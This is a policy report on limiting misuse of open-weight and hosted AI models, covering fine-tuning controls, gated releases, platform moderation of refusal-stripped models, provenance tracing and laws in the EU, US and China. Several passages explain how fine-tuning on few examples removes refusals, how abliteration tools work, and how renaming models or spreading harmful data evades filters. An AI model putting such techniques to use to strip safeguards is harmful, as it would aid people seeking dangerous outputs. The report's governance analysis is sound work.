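In 2023, Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the refusals of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta can't shut down the copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat on other people's computers, whether or not their refusals have been removed.

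Users can still copy a model that runs on a server by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Providers can make this harder by limiting how many requests each customer may send.

Critics of structured access object that it lets a few companies, often with a commercial interest, decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubts that making a technology widely available spreads power evenly. For example, handcuffs are easy to buy, but owning them doesn't give someone the power to make arrests, and an employee can't start using an AI surveillance system on the boss. This argument is stronger for surveillance, which requires cameras and authority as well as a model, than for a programming model, which is useful to anyone with a laptop.

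### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning complicates structured access because customers pay to change the model. Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the provider has several chances to intervene that it would lose by publishing the weights.

A developer or hosting platform can start by checking who its customers are. The UK AI Security Institute recommends "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking, so that a developer can monitor use and grant access selectively. An email address and a payment card prove little about what someone intends, whereas a registered company that has to name a responsible person has more to lose if it misuses the model.

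Next, the provider can screen the training data. Microsoft does this automatically on its Azure cloud service, using categories such as violence, self-harm and hate. If the data contain harmful material above a set severity, the training job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. The main weakness of screening, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes, is that training data can be harmful even when no single item looks harmful.

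Screening also blocks honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected a harmless file as unsafe without saying what was wrong with it. Some such mistakes are unavoidable when few customers are malicious. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 10,000 training jobs are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 18 malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones. Detailed explanations would help honest customers fix their files but would also help misusers learn what the filter misses.

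The provider also controls the training, so it can limit the number of steps, offer only certain methods, or mix safety examples into the customer's data. A minimum dataset size offers little protection. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples, the number Qi and colleagues needed to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. An upper limit on training is more promising, because some defences withstand short training runs better than long ones.

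After training, the provider can test the new model before the customer can use it. Microsoft checks for harmful answers at this point. OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models against its usage policies. In the forum thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer posted a log in which one such test broke down repeatedly because of an internal error. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass on standard questions and still misbehave on others.

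The last control is monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access. A business that builds a product on the model can attach a code to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. However, the codes are optional, and the business is responsible for stopping a blocked person from opening a new account.

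Monitoring is the strongest of these controls because it doesn't depend on guessing a customer's intentions from the training data. Someone who gets a harmful model past every earlier check still has to send it harmful requests on the provider's computers. Monitoring works only if the provider looks at what its customers do and can recognise harmful requests.

### What providers offer now

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it stopped new training by organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using their adapted models until OpenAI retires the base models.

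OpenAI's notice about closing its fine-tuning service gives dates but no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that hosted fine-tuning proved too dangerous. It removes one way to misuse OpenAI's models, but some honest customers who still need fine-tuning will probably turn to open-weight models, which they can train without any checks.

In 2025, Google withdrew fine-tuning from its Gemini programming interface for developers but kept it on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. Anthropic has offered customers little fine-tuning. In 2024 it let them fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service.

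Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, which trains low-rank adapters for open-weight models on the company's own computers. At launch, these included models from Meta and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* requires customers to follow an acceptable use policy and gives the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor them, so neither customers nor outsiders can tell from the terms how closely the company does so.

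Tinker's checks also protect less than OpenAI's, because its customers can download the trained adapters. They could then combine an adapter with a public copy of the original model and run the combined model unobserved. Someone Tinker turns away can rent graphics processors elsewhere, though this takes more skill. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker, is much stricter about its proprietary models. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* gives users no right to fine-tune them or obtain their weights.

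### Trusted access

A provider that blocks dangerous requests from everyone also blocks people who study pathogens to treat disease or look for software flaws to repair them. Trusted access is meant to solve this by verifying some users and giving them fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists whose work depends on a less restricted version of its services. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to get fuller help with defensive work. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, under Project Glasswing.

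OpenAI's schemes relax restrictions for approved users of models that others can use in a more restricted form. Anthropic instead withheld its model from the general public altogether, which gave the selected organisations time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Defenders keep this advantage only until another developer releases a comparable model.

Verification doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an approved researcher can share a password, have it stolen or misuse the model. A self-employed security researcher or a scientist at a little-known university may also struggle to prove what they do, while a hospital laboratory or large security company can do so easily. The provider can reduce both problems by granting access in steps and more closely monitoring users who have less evidence to offer.

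Trusted access also makes ordinary restrictions easier to justify. If a biologist can apply for an exemption, the provider can refuse more requests from anonymous users with less harm to research. An open-weight developer can't set different restrictions for different users, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same file.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers may one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users with approved purposes. They compare this to restricted access to medical databases. Sharing the weights this way would let researchers do work that requires them, but the developer could no longer monitor or withdraw the model.

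### Downloads on conditions

Meta let only vetted users download LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. About a week after the release began in February 2023, someone posted a link on 4chan to a downloadable copy. Meta asked websites to remove copies and download tools, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already saved.

Such leaks become likely as the number of recipients grows. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

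1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. Giving weights to a few outside testers can therefore be reasonably safe, while giving them to a whole research community is close to publishing them slowly. Solaiman notes that researchers share with others in their circles and that developers can't fully monitor this, but still considers gating a useful barrier.

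A developer can also attach legal conditions to a download. Responsible-use licences, which became common with the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, let people use and adapt a model but forbid certain uses. They usually require anyone who shares an adapted version to apply the same restrictions to it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of the company's published weights.

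Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) separates rules for users from rules for the model's behaviour, which developers enforce through refusal training and filters. When a model is hosted, the provider can enforce both together by blocking forbidden requests with a filter and closing the accounts of users who keep trying. Users who download the weights can remove the refusals and filters, leaving only their legal promise to follow the policy.

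To enforce a licence, the developer has to learn of a breach, identify the person responsible, show that the model came from its weights, and find a court with authority over that person. When the model is used privately, the developer usually never learns of the breach. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT, the military adaptation of Llama, because its makers published a paper, and Meta still had no technical way to withdraw the model from them. Someone who creates sexual images of children is already risking prison, so a licence adds almost no deterrent.

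Licences have more influence on organisations with lawyers and reputations. A company that sells access to a model, or builds a product on one, has assets to lose and customers who may ask about its right to use the model. A licence can also give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove an adapted version.

### Staged release

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early example of widening access in steps. In February 2019, the company published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and held back the others because it feared people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It published the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

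OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks during those nine months. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for several ideologies. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had built and published their own model of the same size. The delay gave people time to study the model, but it couldn't have kept the capability from the public for much longer.

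Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI published each version without controls on modification. Releasing the smaller versions first was also a crude safeguard, since they were worse at harmless writing too. A developer could now get a more useful delay by keeping the model the same and changing how people access it.

A developer might begin with a hosted chat service and see what people ask for, which wordings get past the refusals and which filters fail. It could then offer hosted fine-tuning and see what data people bring. It could also give the weights to a few outside testers, who would look for ways to remove safeguards or add harmful skills. After each stage, the developer can repair the model or abandon the release, as long as it has decided in advance what result would make it stop. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time in 2026.

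Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that plans to publish the weights anyway may want to let harmful training data through at the fine-tuning stage, to learn what people would do with an unrestricted model. Misusers would then have little reason to disguise their data. However, misusers who know the weights will be published can wait for them and avoid being watched. The early stages probably reveal more about careless and impatient misusers than about the most capable ones.

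The weights also have to stay secure. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Keeping part of the model back

Some methods let people run most of a model themselves while the developer keeps an essential part. In split deployment, the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the user can't run the whole model alone and the developer can stop serving its part. Casper and colleagues treat such methods as possible stages before a full release because they don't give users independent control of the model.

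Delay is the most obvious drawback. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. If every token needs a 50-millisecond exchange with a server (an invented figure), a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds longer. More than one exchange per token would multiply the delay.

Split deployment may also be insecure. A user can record the server's inputs and outputs, then try to train replacement layers that reproduce those outputs. Research on small models suggests that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. Hiding more of the model should make this harder, but then the developer has to do more of the computing, and the arrangement becomes more like an ordinary hosted service. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden.

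Developers can also tie a model to particular hardware. A secure chip checks that it has permission to run the model, and the developer relies on the chip to prevent the weights from being copied or changed. This might suit a specialised machine whose manufacturer controls all the parts. For general use, everyone would need suitable chips, which could exclude the smaller laboratories and firms that gain most from open weights.

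Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could in principle allow a model to run on the user's computer without revealing its weights. The developer would publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it, so users would have to send every request to the developer first. Current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the leading language models are at least 10,000 times larger.

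Shevlane lists earlier methods for protecting a model on a user's machine. One, MimosaNet, adds weights that leave the model's answers unchanged but make its performance collapse if someone alters the model. Later self-destructing defences have a similar aim, but MimosaNet also blocks harmless changes. For now, keeping the whole model on a server is simpler than any of these methods and gives the developer more control.

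### Rules on hosting platforms

Once people can adapt a model freely, the sites where they share the results become the next point of control. Hugging Face had too many models for anyone to examine by hand, with 3,273,389 public repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove files, disable access to them and close accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also reduce the risk that their files could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, though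 ConductAtlas labels this as a rule for Australian users.

The rules don't settle what to do with a model whose only unusual feature is that it rarely refuses. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. One common tag is "abliterated", a term for models edited to suppress refusals. The total was equal to roughly 0.2% of the number of public repositories on the site that November. The count would miss models without such tags, and it doesn't show how many people used the models or why.

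In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had another version without safeguards on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account offered a model "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others. An uploader could satisfy a rule based on a model's name by giving the same file a more innocent one.

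People who publish models with refusals removed say that removing them does not imply a harmful purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a program for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine". A novelist may want to write a violent scene, and a security researcher may need to reproduce an attack to stop it. Someone who has the weights can also argue that they should choose what to ask, as they do with a search engine or a textbook.

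This is a good reason not to treat every model without refusals as a criminal tool, but a weak reason to host every version without conditions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution means nobody else has to. GLM-5.3 is also capable enough for this to matter, since Anthropic found in September that the model produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

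Software platforms have faced a similar problem for years. GitHub's *Active malware or exploits* permits dual-use material for security research because publishing it helps defenders, and GitHub assumes that people post it with good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict particular material to interrupt an attack. Under *Synthetic media and AI tools*, GitHub judges AI projects in context, including how their makers configured and marketed them. Hugging Face could likewise look at a model's training data, sample outputs and instructions as well as its name. That would take more work but would be harder to evade by renaming the model.

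The case for removal is clearer when a model depicts a particular person. An adapter that makes sexual images of a named woman has hardly any legitimate use without her consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to the company's rules, including consent to how the site represents people's identities. The company's failure to remove the nudification tools that journalists found is therefore mainly a failure to enforce those rules.

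Hugging Face has more control over what visitors do in its Spaces than over downloads. Whoever runs a Space can check images before showing them, but AI Forensics found evidence of such checks in just 3% of the Spaces it audited. Hugging Face could require these checks without restricting who can download a general image model.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, going further than its earlier rule against sexual images. The site cited new legislation and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The ban is easier to enforce than the earlier rule because moderators don't have to predict what each user will generate, but it also removes harmless portraits and parodies.

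Many of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, but the ban took them off a site built for browsing and sharing them. If the large platforms recognised each other's banned files, an uploader would have to alter a banned model or move to a smaller site. Payment companies can influence several sites at once, but they can also push a platform to remove legal material because it is bad for business.

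Automatic scanning works well for some threats. In the case Faisal reports, a researcher scanned every public model on Hugging Face and found five that hid a Windows program for controlling someone's computer. Two were advertised as "uncensored", so people looking for models without refusals were also targets. Hugging Face disabled all five, but one copy was still available on another platform. Scanning can detect hidden software because there is something definite to search for, but it can't detect from a model's weights what its maker intends to do with it.

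### Tracing a model's origin

Knowing which model an upload came from would help a platform find renamed copies and a developer enforce its licence. One method compares the weights directly. If W is a table of weights in the original model and W′ is the matching table in the suspected copy, the difference is

D = W′ − W

Two models trained separately from random starting points usually have very different weights, so D, the difference between them, is about as large as the weights. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights much less. If someone has merged in a rank-8 adapter, D has a rank of at most 8, even if it has 4,096 rows and columns. A rank this low would be extremely unlikely if the models were unrelated.

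Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. A platform could run these on new uploads and attach a warning, or the original developer's licence, to every descendant. This would be particularly useful when an uploader doesn't say which model they started from. Finding out whether the changes were harmful would still require testing the model or examining its training data.

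A second method is watermarking, in which a developer adds a faint pattern to the weights or trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. Marks added only while the model generates text are much weaker, because someone who runs the model can switch them off. A mark in the weights has to survive later training, be hard to spot and not damage the model, and current methods still don't reliably meet all three requirements.

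A developer could put a different watermark in each approved recipient's copy of a model and use it to trace a leak to that recipient. The developer couldn't recall the leaked weights, but the risk of being identified might have made some LLaMA recipients more careful.

The UK AI Security Institute compares such tools to fingerprinting, which helps investigators even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle to wider use is getting them built into the platforms that distribute models. Even then, the tools would cover only models that somebody uploads or investigators recover.

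## What do laws and governments require when weights are released?

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union, the United States or China forbids a developer from publishing a model's weights just because others could adapt the model for harm. Existing rules mostly apply to the original developers of large models, who must run tests, publish documents or register a release. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the weights usually has no duties under these rules, though criminal law may cover what that person makes.

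| Rule | Who is bound | Start | Open weights | Who answers for a modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10²³ training operations | 2 August 2025 | Partly exempt, except at systemic risk | The modifier, normally only above one third of the original compute |
| EU ban on systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Suppliers and professional users | 2 December 2026 | Not exempt | Whoever supplies the modified system commercially or uses it professionally |
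| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | Not exempt | The modifier, only above the same compute threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | Not exempt | No specific rule for small modifications |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, on paper | June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's draft export list | Exporters of listed technology | Registration since 16 October 2026 | Exempt once public | Nobody, if the model was already public |

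### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the European market, wherever they are based. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

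The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on which models the rules cover. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a model is normally covered if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A DNA model such as Evo 2 therefore normally falls outside these rules, however much computing its training took. Face recognition comes under separate rules for high-risk systems. The EU has now postponed most of those rules to December 2027.

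A provider that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify for the exemption, the provider has to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify.

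The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Some capable open models fall below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so

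C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights active for each token and D the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but the developer doesn't have to assume that it will.

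Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties. Its safety chapter for models with systemic risk calls for testing with methods realistic misusers could use, including fine-tuning. This is the closest European rules come to requiring a malicious fine-tuning test. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, makes clear that signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies.

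### The one-third threshold

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

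Take an open-weight chat model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Someone fine-tunes it on 100 harmful questions and answers of 500 tokens each and goes through them five times, for a total of 250,000 tokens. The two amounts of compute are

original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁵) = 1.2 × 10¹⁶

A third of the first figure is 2.4 × 10²³, or 20 million times the compute used for fine-tuning. Yet in 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples removed most of Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals.

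Restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out takes more training, but it also falls far short of the threshold. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.06% of the original compute, about 1/600 of the amount that would make the modifier a provider.

Lawyers describe the threshold as less rigid than this arithmetic suggests. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls it a rule of thumb and says the real test is whether the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) says that regulators will assess changes case by case. The Commission could therefore argue that a tiny fine-tune has significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and uses the one-third threshold to explain those circumstances. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals can reasonably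 expect not to have a provider's duties.

The compute threshold spares the many firms that fine-tune models for ordinary work from having to document every small adapter. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because some of the most harmful changes are among those that need the least compute.

The original provider remains responsible for any further training it does itself, which counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, but it doesn't become the provider of versions modified by others. If its model has systemic risk, it should consider before release what others could do with the weights. If the model is a smaller open one, nobody may have a duty to assess a version modified to remove refusals.

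### Europe's ban on nudification systems

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act kept the main duties on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes that include new bans and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. Two of the bans directly affect adapted image generators, and both began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

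One of the Act's bans covers systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and another covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the law if it intends the system for either purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The Act normally exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from its bans.

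An image editor that undresses people in response to a plain instruction clearly falls under the second test if it lacks safeguards. A general image generator that does so only after a user trains a low-rank adapter is a harder case. The adapter technically changes the model, but it is quick and cheap to make. If regulators count the adapter as a significant modification, the rule probably applies only to the adapter's maker and not to the original developer. If they consider how easy the change is, developers may have to make their generators harder to adapt, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

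The European Union lists filtered training data, refusal training and output filters among possible safeguards. If someone gets around them, the supplier has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. For published weights, the supplier might release a safer version and ask platforms to remove harmful adapters.

The ban may also miss many of the people who make adapters. The Act counts a system as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who uploads one adapter may fall outside that definition, and it isn't clear that an adapter file is an AI system by itself. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would face national criminal law instead.

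### American states

US federal policy on open weights started with a July 2024 report that created no duties. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open models rather than restrict them. The NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify limits, but it wanted the government to collect evidence and prepare to act if that changed.

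California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

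SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, because releasing a model for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. But its compute threshold is ten times Europe's and about 30 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless they also use that much compute. Like the European rules for open models, SB 53 therefore puts no duties on someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars.

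New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to file most incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. These reports are less useful for open weights, because the developer can't restrict them after release.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws his administration considers burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps taken under it. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to follow the state laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

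### Federal access before release

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gives the federal government a way to examine powerful models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme. Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release.

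The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created such a system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none.

In practice, refusing may be difficult. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system because the government has also intervened in particular releases. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner points out that outsiders are therefore unsure which models it covers and who is allowed to read it.

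Developers who release downloadable weights have more reason to want government testing than companies that host their models do, but the tests would have to include fine-tuning. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the tests include it or whether small open-weight developers would have to take part.

### Export controls on two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took much stronger action against Anthropic. The Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July.

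The directive worked so quickly because both models were closed. Egan, a former government lawyer, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lawyers have disputed whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server is an export, since the weights never leave the country.

US export rules generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A rule issued in January 2025 took the same approach, controlling the closed weights of very powerful models but exempting published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

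The government could try to require a licence before weights are published. Since a public download can't exclude foreigners, the requirement would amount to a ban on open release. Another article in Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check every recipient and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

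A ban on publication would also raise a free speech question. In the 1990s, American courts considered whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption software, and some judges treated source code as protected speech. That reasoning may not extend to model weights, because hardly anyone can read billions of them the way people read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway.

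Export controls can't keep foreign models out of the United States either. In 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, and technology companies campaigned against the idea. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away so that it can sell the services around them and make users dependent. This argument about trade and influence would apply even to a model that nobody could misuse.

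### China's draft export list

China's draft controls, published on 16 October 2026, take almost the opposite approach to access from the American directive. They focus on transfers of technology and leave foreigners free to use Chinese models online. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

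A new open release would still need a licence, but would face easier treatment than a private transfer. The commerce ministry said in answers to reporters that it plans to give automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, approved almost as soon as the developer files. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would also need a licence, with easier treatment for lower-risk arrangements such as a company's own overseas cloud. Providing access through a programming interface, website or app would not require a licence.

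Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register before a sale, foreign licence or other covered transfer. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft in the context of competition with Washington, but the draft also addresses misuse directly. The ministry proposes to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict technology for finding software flaws.

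Officials could find it hard to classify a general model that can write malicious code. If they counted it as banned technology, an open release could become impossible, but if they treated it as an ordinary language model, it would probably get an automatic licence. Neither classification would affect someone abroad who later fine-tunes a Chinese model that is already public.

China's domestic rules mostly cover AI services. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China, even if they use someone else's model. A company that adapts an open model for a public chatbot is therefore responsible for what the chatbot produces, while someone who only publishes weights may not be covered. In 2025, Chinese standards bodies also issued a non-binding safety framework, which warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models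 built on it and that criminals can adapt open models. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a general AI law is on the legislature's work plan but that no official draft has appeared.

### Crimes involving tools and images

Criminal law can apply to people whom the rules on AI models don't cover, because it doesn't depend on training compute. In February 2025, the UK government used its Crime and Policing Bill to introduce an offence for AI tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing and supplying such tools, and the maximum sentence is five years.

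Such an offence closely fits the harm that the Internet Watch Foundation has documented. It makes a low-rank adapter trained on pictures of an abuse victim illegal even if the police find no finished images on the owner's computer. It doesn't cover a general image generator, because the developer made it for other purposes. The hardest cases will involve adapters that their makers describe as general tools for adult pornography but offenders commonly use to depict children.

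Developers also need legal protection to test whether models can generate abuse material, since producing an illegal image can be a crime even during a safety test. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and charities run such tests. The EU's new ban also permits testing where national law allows it.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes, subject to certain conditions. Since May 2026, covered websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

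A victim can't use this procedure to have an adapter that makes fake nudes taken down, because the adapter isn't itself an image. The law also doesn't punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private. The law helps most once a picture starts circulating, which is often when the victim first learns of it.

### Release, modification or use

Governments disagree about where to intervene partly because each option works for a different kind of misuse. The best argument for regulating the release is that powerful models come from a few developers whom officials can identify, and nobody can recall released weights. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. They note that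 DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

A release rule in one country can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. Europe partly avoids this by covering anyone who supplies its market, but people who intend misuse can still download a model from elsewhere. Release rules also burden every user of a model because a few would misuse it, so they are easiest to defend when a release would make severe harm much more likely.

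The case for regulating modification is strongest when the change reveals its purpose. Someone who trains an adapter to undress one particular woman knows who the target is, while the developer of a general image generator can't know whom users will target. A rule based on purpose would cover that adapter but not a hospital's fine-tune, whereas Europe's compute threshold exempts both. Such a rule works less well for a model that never refuses, since a novelist and a fraudster could download the same file, and it is hard to enforce on private computers.

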